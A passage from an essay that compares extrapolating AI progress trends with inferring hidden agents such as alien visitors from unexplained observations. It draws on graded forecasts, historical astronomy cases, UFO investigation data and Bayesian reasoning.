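People have also expected faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research recalled that there had been reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 138 minutes, less than a third of that. This was still somewhat longer than the roughly 100 minutes that METR's trend of doubling every seven months would have given, starting from one hour in March. Greenblatt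 put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days, compared with about 210 historically.

### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario draws on extrapolated trends, as well as war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. It gives many figures for specific dates, so it is much easier to check than most writing about the future.

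In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and calculated how fast progress had been relative to the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from 300 to 500 billion dollars in about six months. The scenario had predicted that a leading company would make this rise in two months, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted one.

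| Item | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The last outcome comes from a later review by Benjamin Todd. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across the 2025 predictions, progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that continued, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Progress in computer chess ran at 25 percent of the pace Simon and Newell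 had forecast.

A pace below 100 percent is not a clear failure, because the authors already thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story. They had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

The score depends heavily on the averaging method. The 65 percent figure averages over categories of prediction. With the same data, averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent. In August the graders also dropped some old predictions from the score, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the clear miss on programming. There can be good reasons to replace old data, but the change makes the two grades hard to compare.

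The scenario's time horizon forecast looks accurate or far too optimistic depending on what it is compared with. The graph the forecasters published in 2025 contained an error, so they reported two figures. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace of a typical run of the model behind it. Naam instead compared the scenario with work inside AI companies, and found that it implied an 80 percent time horizon 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's.

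Some misses did not come from extrapolating trends. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues conclude that this has not happened. Their grade for the speed of AI research has meanwhile reversed. In November, they calculated that if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

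### Who underestimated progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, though only a little. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

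Todd included his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and the faster pace continued. Todd attributes his early errors largely to not knowing whether it would last, which led him to often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

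In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
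| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than either the superforecasters or the experts expected, which pushed up all four results in the table, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all four and the experts' figures 1 in 500, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of trusting the experts.

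The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So they did not underestimate AI because of a general habit of expecting too little from technology.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found more optimism a year later. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Less than a year after that paper, AI seems to have solved one. Todd points to OpenAI's September 2026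 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The Navier–Stokes solution came 28 years before the 2024 survey's median date. Assuming an equal chance each year, the panel's forecast implied only about a 6 percent chance of a solution so soon.

No simple trend would have given the right date, because AI had solved no Millennium problems in any previous year. A forecaster could have extrapolated FrontierMath scores, but would then have had to guess what a high score meant for unsolved problems. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

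### Trend lines against expert judgment

Surprisingly little data exists for comparing plain extrapolation with expert judgment on the same questions. The best comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants with two formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of all the forecasts did much better and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

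This result covers all 38 settled questions, most of which weren't about AI. Many were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and predicting those well with a formula takes no insight. The no-change formula would have done very badly on AI test scores. Still, the experts could see the trend and could have copied it, so their adjustments to it didn't help on average.

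Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* allows a rougher comparison. It reports how well 421 survey respondents predicted AI progress in 2025. They volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and most had worked in or studied AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
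| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI suspects that the forecasters missed on Cybench partly because they reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. For revenue, many respondents did extrapolate, assuming growth of two- to threefold a year, but the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of only 19 billion dollars, which was too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

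The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, published in October 2025, recounts a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated the trend in AI scores on a forecasting test and projected parity in about six months. That same month, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably reached parity already.

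Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes this, noting that superforecasters still led the overall ranking and that the settled questions favoured short-term topics with plenty of data. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems on a different set of questions from May to August 2026. Silver's estimate already looks far too long, and the extrapolated line was roughly right.

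### Famous forecasts and self-graded ones

The record is much worse for a different set of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

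Widely publicized predictions get attention because they are extreme, so they are a poor sample of forecasts in general. Most are also about AI's effects on the world and aren't based on a measured trend. Selection can also make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Kurzweil has often retold his success in predicting computer chess, while people whose extrapolations gave the wrong year have had no reason to mention them.

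Grading one's own forecasts is another source of error. In 2010 Kurzweil judged 86 percent of 147 predictions he had made for 2009 correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, they found about 42 percent true or mostly true. Volunteers gave that rating to about a quarter of his predictions for 2019. Todd and *AI 2027* also grade their own forecasts. They publish their misses, which helps, but they still choose which predictions count.

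### What a good year or two can show

People who extrapolated existing trends predicted AI progress in 2025 and 2026 more accurately than those who held the popular view that it would stall. This was true on tests run by many different organizations, and it is good evidence that the inputs were still growing and still producing better models.

This record is much less informative about a forecast for 2035. METR's series starts in 2019, so it is long enough to test seven one-year forecasts that don't overlap, three two-year ones, one five-year one and no ten-year ones. Most of these forecasts are also reconstructed after the fact, because METR only published its chart in March 2025. Forecasts actually made from that chart have been tested for 20 months.

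Accuracy over a year also doesn't show who is right about advanced AI. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results gave little reason to favor either view. Epoch AI explains that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can agree about next year's test scores and still have timelines that differ by decades, because they disagree about what the scores mean. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link in its tournament between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including risks from AI.

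The tournament's next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of this at 1 percent, and the experts put it at 9 percent.

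## Inferring a hidden agent from unexplained data

The claim that alien visitors are already here has no set date for checking it, whereas anyone will be able to check in 2030 whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Supporters of the alien claim argue that alien craft would account for objects that pilots and cameras have recorded and nobody has identified. Astronomers once found a planet by similar reasoning, so the form of the argument can't be the whole problem.

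### Choosing the best explanation

In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave this kind of reasoning its usual name, inference to the best explanation. It means comparing possible explanations of some facts and concluding that the one that would explain them best is probably true. A doctor who sees a child with a fever, a rash and white spots inside the cheeks diagnoses measles, because measles explains all three and most other illnesses explain only one or two.

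The word "best" can mislead. The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, which is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. A conspiracy theory can be very lovely, because it explains dozens of unconnected facts by the actions of a few plotters, and still be very unlikely. A ghost would explain the hole in the flour bag as well as a mouse would, and we reject it only because its prior probability is lower.

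Bas van Fraassen raised a different problem, which is that people can compare only the explanations they have thought of. If the true one is missing, they will pick the best of a bad lot. The doctor's list is long and well tested because physicians have been cataloguing rashes for centuries. A doctor facing a disease new to medicine has no such list, and should trust the best available explanation much less.

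### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the course that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, even after astronomers accounted for the pull of the other known planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. John Couch Adams made a similar calculation in England. A letter with Le Verrier's prediction reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. Galle found Neptune that night, less than one degree from the predicted position.

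Le Verrier put Neptune about a fifth too far from the Sun and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. Galle still found it, because he only needed to know where in the sky to look.

In 1859 Le Verrier announced a similar problem with Mercury. Its oval orbit slowly turns, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is 43 arcseconds a century in modern figures, or one degree in about 8,400 years. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor wrote to say he had seen a black dot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him and was convinced, and the proposed planet soon became known as Vulcan.

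Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades. Two of them reported seeing it during the total eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

Le Verrier used the same method to argue for Neptune and Vulcan, and both times he proposed a kind of object that everyone knew to exist. If anything, the argument for Vulcan looked better, because the method had just succeeded. In 1859 nobody was considering the true explanation for Mercury's orbit, a theory in which mass bends space and time. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart only by looking for the planets. Anyone with a good telescope could see Neptune again the next night, but nobody could do this with Vulcan.

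### Little green men and the God of the gaps

An unseen planet can affect other objects only through its gravity, so a wrong guess about it soon conflicts with observations. A hidden agent is much easier to fit to the data, because it can do whatever its goals and powers allow.

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed a smudge on the paper charts from a new radio telescope. A faster recording in November showed pulses 1.3 seconds apart, far more regular than astronomers expected from a star. The source kept its place among the stars as the Earth turned, so it was probably not a human transmitter. Half joking, Bell and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, labelled it LGM-1, for "little green men".

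Hewish also tested the idea that little green men were sending the pulses. They would presumably live on a planet, and as it circled its star, the pulses should arrive slightly early and then slightly late. He found only the effect of the Earth's own motion. Just before Christmas, Bell found a second pulsing source in another part of the sky, and two civilizations were unlikely to be signalling to us at the same time by the same odd method. Within about a year, most astronomers accepted that pulsars are spinning neutron stars, the collapsed remains of large stars, which sweep a beam of radio waves past the Earth on each turn. Theorists had proposed neutron stars in 1934, but nobody had seen one. In November 1967, an astronomer could therefore have ruled out every known natural source of radio waves, even though the pulses had a natural source.

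People have also used God to fill gaps in science. Isaac Newton thought that the planets' pull on one another would eventually disturb their orbits, and that God would have to correct them from time to time. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the most worrying disturbance, a drift in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn, reverses itself in a cycle of about 900 years.

Some critics of such arguments have been Christians. In 1894 the Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond criticized believers who searched science for gaps to fill with God. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, writing from a Nazi prison in 1944, objected that a God who fills gaps has to retreat whenever knowledge advances. Neither man took this as a reason to doubt that God exists, and many arguments for God don't start from a gap. But when scientists have closed gaps in physics or astronomy, the explanations have been impersonal. This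 record is a reason to expect an impersonal explanation for the next gap, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the gaps that remain open can't count for either side.

### The case for taking UFO reports seriously

UFO reports are the most active modern example. The US government calls UFOs unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP) and began publishing its files on them in May 2026. Some of the files date from the late 1940s, according to ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026) reports that the eighth batch came out on 20 November.

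The economist Robin Hanson thinks that skeptics go wrong at the start, by treating alien visits as almost impossible. No law of physics forbids them, the universe is enormous, and another civilization could easily have a head start of many millions of years. What needs explaining is why visitors would have left the galaxy looking untouched, and why they would neither hide completely nor introduce themselves. Hanson offers a story in four steps:

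1. Life began around some other star and spread on drifting rocks to many young stars, including the Sun.
2. Near one of these sibling stars, it produced a long-lived civilization before it did so here.
3. That civilization chose not to spread across the galaxy, and came here to make sure that we don't either.
4. While it waits, it lets people catch glimpses of its craft.

Hanson gives each step a probability of at least 10 percent if the earlier ones are true, so the whole story has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. He compares this with a murder trial. Roughly one death in 1,000 is a murder, and a victim might have 1,000 associates, so the prior probability that a given associate murdered a given dead person is about one in a million. Juries convict on testimony despite that low prior, and Hanson considers the testimony in the dozen best UFO cases about as good.

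Some of these cases include more than testimony. In November 2004, pilots from the US aircraft carrier *Nimitz* reported a white, wingless object shaped like a Tic Tac off southern California. Radar operators said they had tracked strange objects in the area, and another pilot filmed one with an infrared camera. Hallucination is a poor explanation when several people's reports and several instruments' readings seem to match.

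Vinding (2023), in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, mostly sets the reports aside and asks whether anyone can be more than 99.99 percent sure that there are no advanced aliens on or around the Earth. The usual reason for such confidence is that the sky looks empty. Vinding replies that light from distant galaxies is hundreds of millions of years old, so if a civilization arose there more recently, we could not see it yet. Our own galaxy may also be unusually suited to life, with some 300 million potentially habitable planets.

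Vinding suggests that visitors would stay out of sight because they want information. A civilization with almost any goals would probably benefit from knowing how life and intelligence develop elsewhere, and it would learn this by watching without disturbing anything. Vinding gives a 10 percent prior to the existence of a civilization that could have reached us, and another 10 percent to its being here if it exists, which makes 1 percent overall. He calls his estimates loose and himself fairly agnostic, but argues that even a probability of 1 in 10,000 would deserve attention because so much would depend on the answer. This is a reasonable argument for paying a few people to look into the hypothesis, though it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely.

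Hanson and Vinding show that a prior of one in a billion needs a defence, but their own figures are fragile because they come from multiplying guesses. If each of Hanson's four steps has a probability of 30 percent, the whole story has a probability of about 1 in 120, but if each has 3 percent, that falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. No data favour either guess over the other.

In 2021 Hanson bet a little money on his view by paying another economist, Bryan Caplan, 10 dollars. If Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited the Earth in their lifetimes, he will pay Hanson 10,000 dollars plus 5 percent for each year since 2021. Hanson's side of the bet makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of Caplan becoming convinced is more than about 1 in 1,000. Caplan, who described the bet on Econlib, wrote that Hanson also doubts that aliens are visiting now.

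### The skeptics and the official record

The case against alien craft can be good even if the witnesses are honest and competent. One skeptical blogger grants that the prior for alien craft should be fairly high, that pilots are serious people, and that some of their reports are very hard to explain. The blogger also doubts that any government could keep secret a wingless aircraft generations ahead of known technology. But the blogger objects that eighty years of sightings have produced only the kind of evidence that could exist without aliens. There are blurred videos, distant objects and rumours of captured craft, but no sharp videos, no objects beside a passenger jet, and no piece of a craft in a museum.

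Official investigators have found nothing that changes this. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) collects reports from the armed forces and civilian pilots. The table combines figures from AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* with the previous year's figures from Brown (2026), *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*.

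| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 757 | 319 |
| Resolved | 49 | 114 |
| Awaiting approval for closure | 243 | 3 |
| Archived for lack of data | 444 | 191 |
| In need of deeper analysis | 21 | 9 |

Every resolved case had an ordinary cause, such as a balloon, a bird, a drone, a satellite or, in one case, a man with a jet pack. AARO says it has found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial technology, and no evidence that the government or a company has ever captured any. Some written reports described performance beyond any known technology, but no technical data came with them.

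AARO is still investigating a Navy report of about 100 airborne objects and two surface craft off Virginia, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as a modern military account of a swarm near a US installation. The surface craft were probably uncrewed, which suggests drones more than extraterrestrial craft.

"Archived" means only that investigators could not tell what the object was. AARO has not explained most of its cases, as believers say, but skeptics can fairly reply that a case without data is not evidence for anything.

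### What a video can't show

Some of the videos that the Pentagon has released seem to show impossible speeds. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026), in *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, examined 112 of them and could not work out an object's true speed from any. A camera records only the angle that an object crosses each second. To turn this into a speed, an analyst also needs the distance:

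lowest possible speed relative to the aircraft = angle per second (in radians) × distance

None of the videos gives a distance. In a clip from 1996, an object about 0.012 radians wide crosses the picture at 2.1 radians a second. Any estimate of its size and speed depends entirely on the assumed distance.

| Distance | Lowest speed relative to the aircraft | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 21 metres a second | 12 centimetres |
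| 100 metres | 210 metres a second | 1.2 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 2,100 metres a second, over five times the speed of sound | 12 metres |
| 3 kilometres | 6,300 metres a second | 37 metres |

The same tenth of a second of film could therefore show either a small bird near the camera or an airliner-sized craft moving faster than any aircraft ever built. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu conclude that the videos can neither confirm nor rule out abnormal speeds. Kopparapu told Hanks (2026), in *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, that distance is perhaps the most important missing figure.

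Sometimes a video contains a clue that makes up for this. In July 2025 the crew of a US military aircraft over the Middle East reported six small round objects that changed direction together at an estimated 480 miles an hour. *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2026) measured the brightness of each object frame by frame. All six flickered at steady rates between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, each at its own rate or out of step with the others. Many birds beat their wings at such rates.

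To check that the video itself had not caused the flicker, the team added artificial dots of constant brightness and compressed the video again. The dots varied by less than 2 percent at those rates, compared with 12 to 26 percent for the objects. The team also found flicker at 3.4 to 10 times a second in infrared videos of flying animals.

The apparent speed can also be explained simply. Without a measured distance, a targeting system can only treat an object as if it were where the camera's line of sight meets the sea. Suppose a bird is almost still in the air at 78 percent of the aircraft's height. As the aircraft flies toward it, the point on the sea behind the bird moves the other way about 3.5 times as fast as the aircraft (0.78 divided by 0.22), so the bird seems to fly quickly toward the aircraft. Using an island in the picture for scale, the team calculated that objects at that height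 would be at most about 27 centimetres across.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues found similar flickers in 27 objects in twelve other videos. The team includes Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society, but also Abraham Loeb, the Harvard astronomer who has argued that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua may have been alien technology, so skeptics' hopes alone don't explain the finding.

### Working out the odds

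Suppose several pilots see a wingless white object at the same time, and that the chance of such a report is 0.09 if alien craft are around and 0.01 if they are not. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of alien craft. Someone who starts from even odds ends up at 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and may feel that the evidence has settled the matter, but other priors give very different results.

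| Prior probability of alien craft | After one report with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 1% (Vinding) | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 (Hanson's minimum) | 0.09% |
| 1 in a billion | 9 in a billion |

With Hanson's minimum, the probability after the report is still less than 1 in 1,000, but further reports could raise it quickly. Five independent reports, each with a ratio of 9, have a combined ratio of 9⁵, or about 59,000, which would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 86 percent. The dispute is about whether the reports are independent and whether a ratio of 9 is anywhere near right.

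The reports are often no more independent than those of the twenty witnesses who saw the same bright planet. If one kind of infrared camera makes distant jet exhausts look like strange rotating shapes, it will do so on every aircraft that carries it. Cases in which different instruments agree are therefore stronger, provided the instruments recorded the same object at the same time. In the *Nimitz* case, for example, the pilot with the infrared camera took off later than the pilots who saw the Tic Tac, so the camera may have recorded a different object.

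### The leftovers of a large collection

US air traffic controllers handle about 16 million flights a year. Suppose that some combination of glare, distance and fatigue fools a competent crew once in a million flights. That would happen 16 times a year, and after ten years investigators would have 160 unexplained reports from competent crews. Any large collection of observations contains unexplained cases like these, whether or not aliens exist. A useful test would compare the number of unexplained cases with the number that ordinary errors should produce, but nobody knows how many ordinary errors should produce.

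Hanson's comparison of UFO evidence with murder trials fails mainly because of how the UFO cases are selected. A prosecutor starts with a body and a short list of suspects, whereas believers pick the dozen best cases out of many thousands. Even if every case were a mistake, the best dozen would look very good. Jurors also know that murderers exist, and they know from experience how often witnesses lie or misremember.

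Searching large records for patterns leads to the same problem. *Which beliefs are considered acceptable and which are not?* (2026), an April post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, discusses Hanson's argument about bright points on photographs of the sky taken before anyone had launched a satellite. Hanson takes them for sunlight reflecting off large objects in orbit. The points were 45 percent more common within a day of a nuclear test, with a p-value of 0.008, meaning luck alone would produce a link this strong about once in 125 tries. The post calls Hanson's arguments absolutely ridiculous. That is harsher than the statistics alone justify, but one in 125 is weak evidence when people have had decades of UFO reports, photographs and military dates to compare. Telescope observations and nuclear tests also both depend on the weather, so their dates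 could be linked even if nothing was in orbit.

### "No known explanation" and "no ordinary explanation"

Investigators can check a UFO report against flight records, balloon launches and satellite orbits, but they can't look up where a particular gull was at the time. A report caused by a gull will therefore often remain unexplained after every check, even though its cause is ordinary.

AARO's figures show how much the list of explanations matters. In fiscal 2025 the office began using a better three-dimensional model of how satellites reflect sunlight, which helped analysts resolve 238 reports as satellite flares even though nothing about the sightings had changed. Many of these had been open cases in which pilots described bright orbs, often placing them at 45,000 to 60,000 feet. The satellites were hundreds of kilometres up.

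Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, turn this into a mathematical limit. Suppose that astronomers find something that no known process can explain. It could be the work of aliens or of a natural process that nobody has discovered yet. Kipping and Wright prove that no one can reach odds of O to 1 in favour of aliens unless the prior probability that an undiscovered natural process could explain the event is below

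1 / (1 + O)

That probability has to be below about 9 percent for odds of 10 to 1, and below 1 percent for odds of 100 to 1. An astronomer who was 99 percent sure in November 1967 that there was no unknown natural source of regular radio pulses would have been wrong, as would one who was 99 percent sure in 1859 that Newton's theory of gravity was complete.

Kipping and Wright conclude that people should look for aliens where science already understands the natural processes almost completely. A prime number carved on the Moon would be better evidence than an odd gas in the atmosphere of a distant planet, because geologists understand rocks better than anyone understands the chemistry of distant planets. Sightings in the Earth's sky fall between these two cases, because physicists understand flight very well, but the cameras, eyes and memories that record it go wrong in many ways.

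### Agents with unknown goals

Kipping and Wright also point out that aliens could be behind anything odd a telescope finds, and could be hiding from any search that finds nothing. Because every possible result fits the hypothesis that aliens exist, such a search can't test it.

Fitting everything is a weakness in Bayesian terms, because the probabilities of all the things that visitors might do have to add up to 1. If they might behave in a thousand different ways and we have no idea which, each way gets about 0.1 percent, including hovering near Navy jets and then disappearing. A believer who assigns that behavior 9 percent, as in the example with the pilots, is claiming to know a good deal about what aliens want.

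Hanson replies that human societies also do strange things, such as fighting wars that leave everyone worse off, so we should not be confident that aliens wouldn't behave like this. That is true, but it only shows that the probability isn't zero. If we don't know an agent's goals, we should spread the probability over many kinds of behaviour, and Hanson's 10 percent for this one is generous.

A believer can also adjust the agent's supposed goals after each new objection. If someone asks why alien visitors never land, the believer can say they have a rule against contact. If someone then asks why people see them at all, the believer can say the rule has exceptions. Each addition explains one fact but makes the whole hypothesis less probable, because all its parts must be true together. Le Verrier could not defend his hypothesized planet Vulcan this way, because a planet has no goals to adjust.

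### Photographs that nobody has taken

Bigfoot is a large ape that supposedly lives in North American forests. In the 1960s few people carried a camera in the woods, so the lack of a clear picture was only weak evidence against its existence. Now almost every hiker carries a camera and there is still no clear picture, which is strong evidence that Bigfoot doesn't exist.

Alien craft are a harder case, because phones take poor pictures of distant objects in the sky and a civilization that can cross interstellar space can presumably avoid being photographed. Whether the lack of clear photos counts against visitors depends on what kind of visitors they are. Suppose the prior for any visitors is Vinding's 1 percent, divided among different kinds as follows. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for the evidence we have, which is many blurred sightings and no clear ones.

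| If visitors are here, they | Share of the prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| hide completely | 50% | 1 |
| take no trouble to hide | 40% | about 0 |
| allow only blurred glimpses | 10% | 2 |

If visitors hide completely, the world looks just as it would without them, and people still mistake balloons and satellites for alien craft, so the ratio is 1. If visitors don't hide, they would have been discovered long ago, so the ratio is 0. The average ratio is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so in this example eighty years of UFO reports slightly lower the probability of visitors, from 1 percent to 0.7 percent.

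The shares are invented, and someone who believes in alien visitors can choose different ones. If blurred glimpses are nine times as likely with half-hidden visitors as without any, the average ratio rises to 1.4 and the probability to 1.4 percent. If they are 100 times as likely, the probability rises to almost 10 percent. The case for aliens therefore needs far better reports than ordinary mistakes would produce, and investigators have traced the reports they could resolve to such mistakes.

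The example also shows why Vinding's argument is stronger than most. Most of the remaining 0.7 percent is the probability of visitors who hide completely, which the UFO reports don't support. That part of the case rests on the prior, which comes from a general argument about life in the universe rather than from unexplained sightings.

### When the inference is strong

People sometimes find hidden agents by investigating a small anomaly. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to explain a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time and traced it to a user whom nobody knew. He could have dismissed the discrepancy as a rounding error, and it would not have been enough on its own to convince anyone that a foreign spy was responsible.

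Stoll recorded what the intruder typed. Over many months, the intruder kept returning to search for military files. Stoll guessed that documents about missile defence would hold the intruder's attention, so he filled a directory with invented ones. The intruder stayed connected long enough to read them, which gave the telephone companies time to trace the call to Markus Hess, a hacker in West Germany who was selling what he found to the KGB.

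An intruder was plausible even before Stoll saw the 75-cent discrepancy, because people knew that hackers existed. The hypothesis also led to a specific prediction, that the intruder would go for the false documents, and Stoll could observe the intruder repeatedly. The Neptune hypothesis had the same advantages. The Vulcan hypothesis was also plausible beforehand and led to definite predictions, but observations did not confirm them. The little green men hypothesis led to a prediction about the pulses' timing, which was wrong.

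Believers in alien visitors have a disputed argument for the prior. They can't predict when or where a craft will next appear, so nobody can have instruments ready. Repeated observation may be the easiest of the three to improve. Two cameras a known distance apart can measure how far away an object is, which would remove the ambiguity that makes most of the Pentagon's videos useless. The Galileo Project, which recorded the flying animals in the bird study, is developing such a system at several sites.

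The claim that the six objects were birds can also be tested this way. If Haqq-Misra and colleagues are right, the objects were about six kilometres from the aircraft. If the sensor data that the military removed from the video put them 28 kilometres away, near the surface of the sea, they were flying at about 665 miles an hour and were not birds.

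## How the two arguments differ, and where they are alike

If the military released the missing sensor data, anyone could work out within an hour whether the six objects over the Middle East were birds, but nothing released today could show whether advanced AI will arrive, because that AI doesn't exist yet. The table compares the two arguments on this and five other points, using alien visitors as the example of a hidden agent. Differences of kind hold for any two arguments of these types, but differences of degree depend on the example.

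| | AI trends | Alien visitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A future event | A present fact | Kind |
| Starting point | A quantity that rises regularly | Cases left over after known causes | Kind |
| Proposed cause | Companies that people can visit | Beings nobody has directly observed | Degree |
| Effect of better data so far | The numbers shift but the rise remains | Most resolved cases have ordinary causes | Degree |
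| What would refute it | A long stall, if the forecast has a date | Very little, if the visitors can hide | Degree |
| Scored predictions | Many every year | Hardly any | Degree |

The AI claim is about the future, so the lack of advanced AI in 2026 isn't evidence against its arrival in 2032. If alien craft were already here and not trying to hide, we would expect clear photographs, so the lack of them counts against that claim. This difference spares AI forecasters an objection but doesn't support their argument, since predictions that the world will end have the same advantage.

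The two arguments also use known causes in opposite ways. A forecaster extends the curve because chips, money and research have pushed it up and will probably continue to. A believer in alien visitors starts from the sightings that balloons, birds and satellites don't seem to explain. Learning more about ordinary causes therefore tends to make an AI forecast more precise, though it doesn't necessarily move the predicted date earlier, while it leaves the believer with fewer unexplained sightings.

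The causes in the two arguments differ in degree. AI companies are easy to observe, but AI forecasts also rely on some causes that nobody has seen. A forecast for 2035, for example, probably assumes that researchers will find methods nobody has thought of yet. An argument for an unseen cause can still be good if the cause is of a familiar kind. Le Verrier had never seen Neptune, but he knew of other planets. Researchers have likewise found new methods before, most recently with reasoning models, whereas aliens have never been confirmed as the explanation of anything.

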